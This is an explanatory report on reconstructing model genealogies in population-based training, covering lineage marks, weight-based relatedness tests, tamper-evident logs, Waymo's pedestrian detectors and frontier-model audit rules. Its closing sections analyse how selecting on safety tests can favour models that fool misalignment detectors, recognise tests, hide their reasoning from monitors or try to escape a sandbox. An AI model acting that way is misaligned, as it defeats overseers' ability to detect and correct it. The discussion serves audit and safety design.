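| Model C | 3c | a1 | 07 | e5 | 5f | c0 | 2a | d4 |

The lists of marks for A and B match through generation 4 and differ from generation 5 on, so their last common ancestor dates from generation 4. The lists for B and C match through generation 7, so A's line split off first, and B and C separated three generations later. At each split, one member copied another, and both then drew new marks. The marks don't show which member was copied, because both had the same list immediately after the copy.

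In a long run, the program may have to delete some marks to save memory. The common ancestor then lies between the last matching mark and the generation before the first mismatch.

| Marks kept | Common ancestor of A and B | Common ancestor of B and C |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | Generation 4 | Generation 7 |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | Generation 4 or 5 | Generation 6 or 7 |
| 1, 5, 7 and 8 | Generation 1 to 4 | Generation 7 |

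The last two rows use the same amount of memory. Evenly spaced marks date both splits to within two generations, while mostly recent marks date the later split exactly but the earlier one poorly.

Short marks save memory too, but they sometimes match by chance. Two independent one-byte marks match once in 256 cases, and two one-bit marks match half the time. If A and B had one-bit marks and drew the same bit by chance in generation 5, they would seem to have separated one generation later than they did. A mismatch proves that the lines had separated, but a single matching bit is only weak evidence that they hadn't. Five chance matches in a row have a probability of 3%, so the 95% range for the common ancestor would run from generation 1 to generation 5.

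### Memory and precision

Moreno and colleagues compare several rules for deleting marks. Keeping every hundredth mark dates any ancestor to within 100 generations, but the list of marks grows with the run. Another rule doubles the spacing whenever the list gets too long. With at most 21 marks, it limits the error to a tenth of the run's length, or 100,000 generations in a run of a million.

A third rule keeps recent marks close together and spreads out the older ones, so the error is proportional to the time since the common ancestor. The table shows how many marks this rule keeps for different maximum errors.

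| Length of run | Error up to 25% | Error up to 10% | Error up to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 generations | 26 | 41 | 80 |
| 1 million generations | 50 | 85 | 184 |
| 1 trillion generations | 102 | 177 | 396 |

Tests of the method simulated marks on known family trees from evolution experiments with 100 to 165 individuals and 500 to 5,000 generations. With 64 bits per individual, the rebuilt trees captured 48% to 86% of the information in the true ones. One-bit marks did better than 64-bit marks in 20 of 30 comparisons and worse in three, probably because many more of them fit into the same space.

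Trees that grew under random selection were among the harder to rebuild. Moreno and colleagues suspect this is because many of their branches split close together near the end. PBT trees may have the same problem, since they have a long shared lineage that branches only near the end.

### Tests on very large processor arrays

The method is meant for systems where central record-keeping is impractical. In *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale*, Moreno, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a Cerebras chip with 850,000 small processors, each with about 48 kilobytes of memory. Each processor held 32 very simple agents and exchanged some of them with its neighbours without waiting for the other processors. Every agent carried 64 one-bit marks.

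The largest runs used 562,500 processors to simulate 18 million agents and completed a million generations in just under a minute. In an emulation of nine processors, adding the marks roughly halved the speed, from 47,175 to 24,138 generations per second. The relative slowdown would be much smaller for agents that need more computation.

Nobody recorded the true family tree of the large runs, so the accuracy of the rebuilt trees is uncertain. In the nine-processor emulation, each founder had a permanent tag. The rebuilt trees grouped agents with the same tag but made some separate lines look more closely related than they were, as one expects from one-bit marks. On the real chip, the trees differed consistently between runs that allowed beneficial mutations and runs that didn't. This suggests the trees reflect real differences in evolution, but it doesn't test individual branches.

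Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis*, made rebuilding the trees much faster. Their program took about three seconds for 10,000 agents, compared with 15 minutes for the earlier one, and rebuilt two trees of a billion agents each in 2.9 and 2.6 hours. They measured accuracy only in simulations of 100 agents over 500 generations, by checking whether the rebuilt trees correctly showed which two of three agents were most closely related. The average error fell from 37% with 8 bits per agent to 2% with 64.

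### Marks in a population of neural networks

A PBT team doesn't need to shorten or delete marks to save memory. In Xu and colleagues' eight-member language-model run, each learner had about 165 scored evaluations. One 64-bit mark per evaluation would take 1.3 kilobytes per learner, compared with 0.22 gigabytes for a checkpoint. Marks of that length are so unlikely to match by chance that an auditor can ignore the possibility, and if none are deleted, the auditor can date every split to a single interval between evaluations.

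The marks must come from their own source of random numbers. If a recipient copied the donor's random-number state and drew its next mark from it, both models would get the same mark and look like a single lineage. The recipient should also copy the donor's list along with the weights. The list's length then shows how many intervals of training the weights have had, which the learner's clock does not.

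Hyperparameters can come from different ancestors than the weights, so each hyperparameter would need its own list. For the 55 hyperparameters in that run, these lists would add about 73 kilobytes per checkpoint.

If all final models share one ancestor, their early marks are identical. Saved checkpoints from extinct branches would fill in part of the tree, but when a copy overwrites an unsaved model, that model's marks are lost. The 2022 design by Moreno and colleagues leaves room for other data in each mark, so a team could add the slot number and score. This would preserve the scores of the winning model's ancestors but not those of the models they outperformed.

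The marks are ordinary data stored beside the weights, so anyone who can write to the checkpoint can change them. They help when a developer has lost records, but they are weak evidence if the developer is dishonest.

### Testing whether two networks are related

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether two networks began from independent random weights. The method uses the hidden units, which compute a layer's intermediate values. Reordering these units together with their connections doesn't change what the network computes, so similar units in two independently trained networks would occupy the same positions only by chance. But fine-tuning usually leaves each unit where it was.

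The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether paired units tend to have the same positions. With four units, all four would line up by chance once in 24 cases. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a partial alignment can be strong evidence that the models are not independent. The test gives an exact p-value, the probability of an alignment at least this good if the models were independent.

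Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. It gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained from Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself.

A developer can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after training. A second test therefore aligns the units before comparing the models. Its result isn't an exact p-value, but it was close to zero for every related pair tested, including some with whole layers retrained from scratch. On 141 independent pairs, the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

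Both tests treat two descendants of the same model as related, just as they do a parent and child. In a PBT population with different initial weights, they could show whether the final models share one founder. Once one founder has taken over, however, every pair is related and the tests can't show the branching order. Xu and colleagues' learners started from a shared base model, so the tests would only have confirmed a relationship that was already known.

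### Rebuilding a tree from the weights

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, also try to recover each model's parent. They first measure the distance between the weights of every pair of models. In a three-level tree of 21 models, this distance had a 0.99 correlation with the number of steps between the models in the tree.

Distance doesn't show which model came first, so they also measure how many extreme values the weights contain. For each layer, with weights w and mean μ, they calculate the kurtosis

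E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

and add up the results. The score tends to rise during general pretraining and fall during fine-tuning on a narrower task. An algorithm then chooses the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for any link that runs in the wrong direction.

Horwitz and colleagues assembled more than 500 models for their tests and report that the method rebuilds complex trees. But the user has to specify whether each model went through general or specialised training. A wrong label reverses the expected direction, and the right label isn't always obvious, because a pretrained model can go through further general training.

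Suppose a PBT recipient copies a donor's weights, and both models then move a distance of 1 from those weights in unrelated directions. They end up about √2 (1.4) apart. The recovery algorithm can link both models to the copied checkpoint if it survives. Otherwise, it may make one model the parent of the other, although they are siblings.

Mutations also change the learning rate, so one model can move further from its parent in one interval than another does in ten. This makes weight distance a poor measure of time. The inherited marks avoid this problem because each interval adds exactly one mark, no matter how much the weights change.

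For adapters, Horwitz and colleagues measure the distance between two models by the rank of their difference, which is the number of independent directions in it. This works when each round of fine-tuning adds a new adapter. In Xu and colleagues' population, copies kept training the same rank-8 adapter, so the difference between any two has a rank of at most 16 and would usually reach that limit, whether the models separated one copy ago or twenty. An auditor would have to use ordinary distance instead.

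*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many methods simply name the most similar candidate. In a population of near-copies, several candidates may fit almost equally well, so a list of possible donors would be more useful. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) describe a tool that can return no verdict when the evidence is weak.

### A log that reveals later changes

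A log can record the scores and random draws that the other methods can't recover. To make later edits detectable, the program can link the entries with hashes. If e_t is entry number t and H is a hash function, the program computes

h_t = H(h_{t−1}, e_t).

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an entry changes its hash and every later one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes such a chain for a single training run, with the data, evaluation scores and a fingerprint of the weights in each entry. In a population, the entry for a copy could include the latest hashes of both the donor and the discarded model. Altering the discarded model's score afterwards would then break the copy's chain too.

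An auditor can check one event without reading the whole log. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses a hash tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. The developer signs the root. For a log of 2,000 decisions, an auditor could check any one decision with 11 other hashes.

A developer who controls the whole log can change an entry, recompute all the hashes and sign the new root. The developer therefore has to deposit hashes with an outside party during the run. With hourly deposits, the developer can change only the entries made since the last deposit without being detected.

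| Evidence | What it can show | What the developer must have done honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited marks | Branching order and dates for saved models | Run the marking code and leave the marks unchanged |
| Weights | Whether models are related, and sometimes the likely parent | Hand over the real models without disguising them |
| Hash-linked log with outside deposits | Every logged event, including scores and random draws | Write true and complete entries at the time |

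The weight tests require the fewest assumptions, because a very small p-value from Zhu and colleagues' first test is strong evidence of a relationship even if the developer is dishonest. A large p-value doesn't prove independence, since the developer may have shuffled the units.

Hashes can reveal whether a score was changed after it was recorded, but not whether it was correct, so an auditor still has to re-evaluate some checkpoints. *Training Witnesses* (2026) reduces the need to trust the developer by having a separate program certify the record. The auditor then has to trust that program and the machine it runs on.

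A developer could also leave some members out of the log, for example to hide how many models it discarded. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes taking snapshots of weights from randomly chosen chips and requiring the developer to produce a training record that matches each one. If one of eight equally sized members were missing from the log, 20 random snapshots would have about a 93% chance of including it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that the chips could sign these snapshots themselves, and estimates that this is one to five years away.

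## Waymo's pedestrian detectors: population training in a safety-critical product

In 2019, Waymo reported using population-based training on a network that helps its self-driving cars detect pedestrians. A company that puts such a network on the road has to argue that the network is safe. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, describes what such an argument needs for a machine-learned component. The argument for a population-trained detector would also need some evidence about the detector's lineage, but the main evidence would probably be tests of the finished detector.

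### Fewer false alarms at high recall

*How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) describes Waymo's joint project with DeepMind. Both companies published the account on their websites, and all its figures are self-reported.

The first experiments trained a region proposal network, which draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in the sensor data. The team measured recall (the share of real pedestrians that the network finds) and precision (the share of its detections that are real pedestrians). They aimed to keep recall above 99% while reducing false positives. High recall matters most in the first stage of a typical two-stage detector because a later stage can reject a false box but can't recover a pedestrian that the first stage missed.

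The number of false positives changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't optimise this goal directly, but selection can.

The program evaluated every network every 15 minutes, using hundreds of machines in Google's data centres. At that rate, a population of 20 would produce 13,440 scores in a week. With that many scores, a network could win because it happened to fit the images used for scoring. The team therefore chose networks by their scores on a validation set separate from the training data, then checked final performance on a third set that no network had seen in training or competition.

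The third set matters because a network can pass validation by luck, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 20 networks all have a true recall of 98.9%, just below the target, and the validation set contains 10,000 pedestrians. Each network has about a 16% chance of scoring above 99%. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is about 97%. That network would still have only about a 16% chance of passing on a fresh set of the same size. Networks tested on the same images tend to make some of the same errors, which lowers the real risk of a lucky pass, but scoring them repeatedly raises it.

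The team also had trouble with PBT's greediness, so it divided the population into "niches", where networks competed only within their own group. It also tried fitness sharing, which favors networks that differ from the rest.

Both changes affect an audit. If no weights cross between niches, each niche keeps its own ancestors, so the final population retains more of its early variety. To recalculate a network's score under fitness sharing, an auditor would also need the other networks, as with the game-playing agents.

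According to Chen, the PBT networks produced 24% fewer false positives than the hand-tuned equivalent while keeping recall high. The practical gain depends on how many false positives the hand-tuned network produced, which Chen doesn't give. If both networks found 990 of 1,000 pedestrians, switching to the PBT network would raise precision from 90% to 92% if the hand-tuned one had 110 false positives, and from 50% to 57% if it had 990.

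Chen also reports that PBT found a better schedule than the one used for Waymo's previous network, with half the training time and resources, and that it needed half the computation of a parallel random search. Chen doesn't state whether these figures include the frequent evaluations. Chen also gives no population size, number of runs or measure of spread, so outsiders can't tell how reliably the method produced these gains.

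### A later Waymo method

After these experiments, Waymo built PBT into its training infrastructure and, according to Chen, applied it to many different models. A team from Waymo and Google then developed a related method for lidar, which maps the surroundings with laser pulses. *Improving 3D Object Detection through Progressive Population Based Augmentation* (Cheng, Leng et al., 2020) describes using it to tune data augmentation, the random changes made to training scenes, such as rotating them or pasting in extra objects. Each population had 16 models.

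The new method tunes only some of the augmentation settings at a time, while the earlier Population Based Augmentation tunes them all at once. The table compares their average precision, in percent, on the moderate-difficulty test cases of KITTI, a public driving dataset.

| Search method | Cars | Pedestrians | TPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 74.9 | 44.7 | 8,000 |
| Population Based Augmentation | 75.0 | 34.5 | 256 |
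| Progressive version | 77.7 | 44.1 | 256 |

The earlier population method produced much worse pedestrian detectors than random search, though it used far less computation. Random search also had an advantage because the team had already narrowed the range of settings it searched. Half of the 256 TPU-hours were spent waiting for evaluation results, so a compute comparison can depend heavily on whether it counts waiting time.

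The progressive version also complicates the genealogy. When a new model starts tuning an operation that its parent did not tune, it takes the settings from the best earlier model that tuned it. A detector's settings can therefore come from a model that contributed none of its weights, as in the language-model population described earlier.

Neither publication shows whether the cars on the road today use a population-trained detector.

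### What AMLAS requires of model training

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) introduced AMLAS, a method for building confidence in a machine-learned component as part of a system's safety case. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety argument, the safety requirements, the data, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument.

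*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a stop sign detector as its worked example. The detector must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres on the car's path. Its probability of reporting a sign where there is none must be below 1% per frame.

At the model-learning stage, the developers create a candidate model, test it on data held back from training, and repeat the process if it fails. They record each decision about the model's structure, training method and hyperparameters in a development log, with the reasons for it. The log supports the claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are each appropriate for the safety requirements.

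Ancestry can matter even for an ordinary model. The stop-sign developers may start from the weights of a network for an autonomous truck because they expect the truck and their own vehicle to encounter similar road scenes. The log would record this decision and the reasons for it.

Because training is partly random, the developers may produce many models that all meet the requirements. They might choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms, and record why. In PBT, a program makes this kind of choice throughout the run, so nobody could write a separate justification for every copy. It would be more practical for the developers to justify the selection rule and fitness measure once, and have the program log each decision.

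The fitness measure needs careful justification. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system for pedestrians in a driving simulator. A main lesson was that the function used to choose a model contains essential trade-offs, so the whole project team has to agree on it. If Waymo's fitness measure treated 99% recall as a strict minimum, a network with 99.9% recall would have no advantage over one with 99.1% and the same precision, and a safety engineer might well object to that.

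AMLAS uses three data sets. Developers build models with the development data, which include the training and validation sets, and assess candidates with the internal test data. The third set, the verification data, is for testing the model that the developers consider ready for release. The people who collect and manage it must work independently of the developers and should look for realistic cases in which the model might fail.

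Waymo's validation set would count as development data, because selection depended on it. Its third set could be internal test data or verification data, depending on who controlled it and how often the developers used it. Chen doesn't give these details.

In Borg and colleagues' project, two organisations developed the detector, and engineers from a third, who had no part in the development, led the verification. The development log is short because they trained a single network for ten passes through the data. A population's log would have to cover thousands of evaluations and copies.

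Following AMLAS does not prove that a component is safe. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method in case studies, and they list how to choose precise safety metrics as an open question.

### An illustrative argument for a population-trained detector

This example uses invented details and is not Waymo's safety case. Suppose a company trains 20 pedestrian detectors for a week, copies weights between them, and wants to deploy the best one. The company requires recall above 99% and a low false-alarm rate.

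| Claim | Lineage evidence | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its requirements | Fitness measure and detection threshold behind each score | Results on verification data |
| Selection data were separate from verification data | Hash of the data behind every score, including those of discarded models, and the origin of the initial weights | Access records and collection dates |
| The final model is correctly identified | Hashes of the selected checkpoint and every later conversion | Hash of the model in the car |
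| The detector has not inherited known failures | Affected checkpoints and their descendants | Targeted tests of the final model |

The first claim depends mainly on tests. If a test is to show with 95% confidence that recall is above 99%, the detector can miss at most 83 pedestrians in a test of 10,000, or none in a test of 299. Each pedestrian must be a different person, because several frames of the same person are not independent tests.

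The lineage evidence for this claim shows how the fitness scores relate to the requirements. A detector reports a pedestrian only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but causes more false alarms. Borg and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.448 to limit false positives to about one per 1,000 images. If the threshold varied between population members, it could affect their scores, as the evaluation temperature could for the language models.

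The second claim requires records for the whole population, because the program may have used verification data to score a model that it later discarded. It also requires records of how the initial weights were trained, because an earlier project may have used images that are now in the verification set. Comparing file hashes won't reveal near-duplicates, such as two frames taken a fraction of a second apart. Borg and colleagues avoided near-duplicates across their training and validation sets by keeping all frames from each video sequence in the same set.

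If the detector fails verification and the developers change the fitness measure in response, the verification data indirectly influence selection in the next run. The log should therefore record every use of the verification set, and the company may eventually need new verification images.

For the third claim, the company needs the hash of the selected checkpoint and a record linking that checkpoint to the deployed file, because the file may change after training. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the car's computer uses a lighter software library that stores the weights with less precision. The deployed file then has a different hash from the checkpoint. It may also perform worse, so the company has to repeat the tests on the car's hardware.

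The fourth claim is the hardest to support. If wheelchair users make up 0.5% of the pedestrians in the validation set, a detector that misses all of them could still have a recall of 99.5%. It might also produce fewer false alarms if it has learned to ignore low objects with wheels, such as shopping trolleys. Selection could then spread this failure through the population of models.

If an engineer finds the failure in one checkpoint, the genealogy shows which later models descend from it. But ancestry doesn't establish whether a model has the failure, so the company still has to test the final detector on wheelchair users. If that detector has the failure and the population had niches, a detector from another niche might not.

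Borg and colleagues tested separate groups in this way, including children, running pedestrians and people partly outside the image. Such groups must be large enough, because a detector that finds all 200 wheelchair users in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as 1.5%.

### The case for testing the finished detector

An engineer could reasonably object that most of this history is irrelevant to safety. A detector's behaviour depends on its final weights, its software and its input. If a population and a single training run produced identical files, the resulting detectors would be equally safe on the same hardware. AMLAS already allows for some randomness in training and uses separate verification to check the result.

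Waymo's cars detect pedestrians with several networks and other methods, so the effect of one network's mistake depends on the rest of the system. Borg and colleagues found that some of their detector's errors would not have been errors for the car. For instance, their test counted a badly sized box around a real pedestrian as a false positive, but braking would still have been correct if that person was on a collision course. They therefore also planned to test the complete braking system in 38 simulated scenarios and in versions of these with random changes of up to 10%.

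For a detector with measurable requirements, this objection is largely right. A company with limited time would probably learn more from extra tests on rare situations than from reconstructing every copy. It could also support its claim that the verification data was kept separate much more simply, by collecting those images after the last selection event, because the program can't have selected models on images that did not yet exist. The company would still have to show that it did not change the detector after seeing the results, and that the new images were not just easy scenes from familiar streets.

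Paterson and colleagues consider complete test coverage unlikely for most real systems, so a company may discover a fault only after deployment. Suppose it learns that some validation labels were wrong and that detectors had scored lower during selection for finding partly hidden pedestrians. With a full genealogy and archived scores, it could identify the copying decisions that the labels might have changed and focus new tests on partly hidden pedestrians. Without those records, it could still test the deployed detector, but it could not tell how much the faulty labels had affected selection in the rest of the population.

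## What audits and safety cases for frontier models ask about training history

A pedestrian detector has a measurable job, so developers can argue for its safety mostly from tests of the finished network. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, can't list everything their models should and shouldn't do, so they may have to rely more on evidence from training. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases, the EU AI Act and a new Illinois law on audits all call for some of this evidence, but they were written with a single model in mind. In population-based training, a safety test also becomes harder to interpret once it influences which model survives.

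### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, states that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". Feakins and colleagues define a safety case in terms of whether a system is safe to deploy, whereas OpenAI's version would help decide whether training may continue. It could therefore cover models that customers never use.

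Several of the guidelines concern records. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts of the agents' actions in write-once storage so that nobody can edit them. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that developers should be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers, so that they can remove its effects.

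In a population, copying a member's weights is an even more direct downstream use. If member F turns out to be deceptive, its descendants have inherited its weights, and other members may have trained on its answers. To follow this guideline, a developer would need to record whose weights each member inherited and which model produced or graded each piece of training data.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists further items from the guidelines, including analysis of earlier runs, audits, root-cause investigations and the ability to roll a run back. He objects that a misaligned attempt should count as an incident even if something stopped it. This matters in population-based training because a member might try to escape its sandbox, and a routine copy from another member might overwrite its weights an hour later. Unless the developer records the attempt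 and saves a checkpoint, investigators can't study the model that made it.

The guidelines are voluntary, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to EU and California rules, covers models that the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", so it would usually not cover a discarded member of a population.

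### The EU's technical documentation

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation of each general-purpose model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. These duties have applied since August 2025.

*Annex XI* (European Union, 2024) requires developers to describe at least the "training methodologies and techniques", the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". They must provide this information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

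That last phrase probably covers the selection rule, so a developer who described the training loss but not the fitness measure would leave out part of the answer. The wording covers discarded members less clearly. A description of the method might explain that eight models trained in parallel and that weak ones copied strong ones, but nothing in these phrases requires a list of the copies or the scores of the discarded models.

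Developers can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. Its Transparency chapter covers the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. Measure 10.1 of its Safety and Security chapter deals with the second section of Annex XI, which applies to models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm.

### Annual audits in Illinois

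The Illinois law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but neither requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

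The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its "internal controls". DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Act barely defines this term. It mentions only the senior staff responsible for "such implementation", which seems to mean implementing the developer's frontier AI framework, its published plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Training records matter to the audit mainly if the developer's framework mentions them. If a developer promises in its framework to log every selection event, an auditor can check whether it did. If dropping that promise later were a material change, the developer would have to publish and justify it within 30 days. If the framework never mentioned selection, the auditor would have much less reason to ask about it.

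The Act's other main source of information is a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists the report's contents, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and summaries of risk assessments. These all concern the released model. The public sees only a redacted version of the audit report, and a developer might well treat the model's genealogy as a trade secret.

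| | OpenAI's guidelines | EU AI Act, Annex XI, Section 1 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, September 2026 | Law, applied since August 2025 | Law, audits from 2028 |
| Main subject | Frontier reinforcement learning runs | General-purpose models | Compliance, controls and deployed models |
| Selection criteria | Partly, through reviews of grading and earlier runs | Probably, as part of what the model optimises | Only if the developer's framework covers them |
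| Discarded members | Their transcripts and downstream uses | At most a general description | Only if the developer's framework covers them |

None of the provisions quoted here mentions populations or copying between models. A developer could satisfy the EU and Illinois wording by reporting that its final model passed a safety test, without reporting how many related models had failed it.

### When a safety test decides which model survives

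Suppose a training method produces good models half the time and bad ones, which have some dangerous behaviour, the other half. A safety test passes 90% of good models and 20% of bad ones. If a company trains one model and it passes, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is good:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%.

If the company trains eight models and deploys one that passes, the answer depends on how the models are related, how the company chooses and what the auditor knows. The table is for a test whose errors are independent, so misjudging one bad model does not make the test more likely to misjudge another.

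| Relation between the eight models | Choice among those that pass | What the auditor knows | Chance that the chosen model is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Random | It passed | 82% |
| Independent | Highest fitness, where bad models always score higher | It passed | 43% |
| All good or all bad | Random | It passed | 55% |
| All good or all bad | Random | It passed, as did five others | 99% |
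| All good or all bad | Random | It passed, as did three others | 9% |

In the first row, selection does no harm because each model is a separate draw. The company rejects the models that fail, and the one it keeps is as trustworthy as a single model that passed.

The second row adds a fitness score that rewards the bad behaviour, as a faulty verifier might reward cheating. The chosen model is then good only if no bad model passes the test, which has a probability of about 0.9⁸, or 43%. In a population of 20, it would be 12%. The chosen model is less likely to be good than an untested model. In practice, bad models won't always outscore good ones, but any fitness advantage they have makes the chosen model less likely to be good.

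The third row resembles a population in which every model descends from one ancestor. If that ancestor was bad and further training didn't change this, all eight models are bad, but the chance that at least one passes is still 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. If all eight are good, it is almost 100%. Finding a model that passes therefore raises the chance that it is good only from 50% to 55%.

The last two rows show what the discarded models' results add. With k passes out of eight, the odds that the whole population is good are

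4.5^k × 0.125^(8 − k) to 1,

because a good model is 4.5 times as likely as a bad one to pass and an eighth as likely to fail. With six passes, the odds are about 130 to 1. With four, they are about 1 to 10. The chosen model passed in both cases, so an auditor who sees only its result can't tell them apart.

Test errors may not be independent for closely related models, which can share a quirk that makes the test give the wrong result. If they all share the same errors, eight tests provide no more information than one. The chosen model's chance of being good is then 82% again, and an auditor who treated eight passes as separate confirmations would be far too confident.

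### Rejecting bad models and training models to pass

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defends the use of tests to reject models. In its example, a developer has a list of training ideas, each of which produces an aligned model 10% of the time. A detector passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make that model pass.

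If the training loss includes a penalty for failing the test, gradient descent can make just the small change needed to pass. The final model passes, but its chance of being aligned probably stays at 10%. The author acknowledges that this is an intuition about how training would behave, not a mathematical result.

Alternatively, the developer could test a model only after training, discard it if it fails, and train a new one with another random idea. The model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, by the same calculation as before. Only 18% of models would pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six on average.

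The essay compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers on the street to translate a sentence. The test works fairly well unless a poster has already announced the sentence and a large cash prize, because then people who don't speak French will look up the translation.

The author concedes that rejection helps less when the detector is poor or few models are aligned. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, rejection raises the chance of getting an aligned model to 2%. A commenter also doubted that the training ideas would succeed or fail independently, since alignment might be easy enough for many of them to work or so hard that almost none do. The author agreed that rejection helps only if some ideas work and others don't.

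*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a published reply, questions the sharp division between training and validation. An ordinary training loss already contains many proxies for alignment, meaning measurable quantities related to it. The reply argues that a developer should train on some proxies and hold out others, because the held-out proxies determine how well the developer can still measure alignment.

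### Why population-based training lies in between

Population-based training doesn't follow gradients of the fitness score, so it can't easily find the precise change to the weights that would fool a detector. Choosing one donor from 13 candidates conveys at most 3.7 bits, so the donor choices for the 82 copies in Xu and colleagues' language-model run conveyed at most about 300 bits. The decisions about when to copy could add a few hundred more. A single gradient update, by contrast, separately adjusts each of about 16 million weights.

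This supports the view that selecting on a detector is safer than training against it. However, a few hundred bits may be enough to select a trick that some member of the population has already learned, such as behaving well whenever a task looks like a test.

After a failure, the essay's developer starts again with a new idea, while a population replaces the failed model with a copy of one that passed. If that model passed because it fooled the detector, the copy will probably fool it too.

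Suppose four good models and one bad one pass the first test, and each of the three that failed copies one of those five at random. If the test has no further effect and the models are otherwise equally fit, random copying will eventually leave a population descended from just one of the five, with a one in five chance that it's the bad one. The average share of bad models across runs doesn't change, but each run ends with a population that is entirely good or entirely bad, as in the third row of the table.

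Testing again in each generation helps less than it seems. In the earlier example, 20% of bad models pass on average, but some may be much harder to detect than others. Suppose a quarter of the bad models pass 65% of the time and the rest only 5%. Most bad models that survive the first test belong to the harder-to-detect group, so the survivors and their copies pass the second test 54% of the time.

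| Tests passed in a row | Chance of being good if every pass were independent evidence | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 95% | 88% |
| 3 | 99% | 91% |

These figures assume that training creates no new ways to pass. If training produces a bad model that passes 90% of the time, as a good one does, the test can't distinguish them. A graded score is riskier than a pass or fail, because selection can favour each small step towards a model that the detector misses.

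Selection on safety tests can also happen outside automated population-based training. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on tests of deception and of staying within its authorised scope. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, the company hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning runs. If one of those runs produces a model that passes, auditors should consider its results alongside those of the rejected models from the same base.

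OpenAI's guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since the model could otherwise learn to hide its intentions from anyone who monitors it. In population-based training, the fitness score would also have to exclude that reasoning. If members had their weights overwritten because of suspicious reasoning, selection would favour members that hid it, even if no grader ever saw the reasoning.

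### Auditing the history or testing the final model

The simplest remedy is to keep one test out of the selection process. Suppose eight models are all good or all bad, and the survivor has a 55% chance of being good. If it then passes a reserved test of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first test's, that chance rises to 84%. If the survivor was chosen by a fitness score that favours bad models, passing the reserved test raises its chance from 43% to 77%.

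There is a strong argument for concentrating on the final model. People will use that model, not its ancestors, and the laws focus on deployment for the same reason. A fresh test also takes far less compute than counterfactual replays.

But an auditor has to know that the test was fresh. If the program or an engineer ever used it to choose between models, it is no longer independent of selection. To check this, the auditor needs a record of every fitness measure and every use of the test, including on models the developer discarded. AMLAS keeps its verification data separate for much the same reason.

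A reserved test may also share a weakness with the tests used in selection. OpenAI recommends that developers track whether their models recognise when someone is testing them. A model that recognises tests in general may pass a new one as easily as the old ones. Earlier checkpoints could then be informative, because some of the model's ancestors or discarded relatives may have behaved badly in tests before they learned to recognise them.

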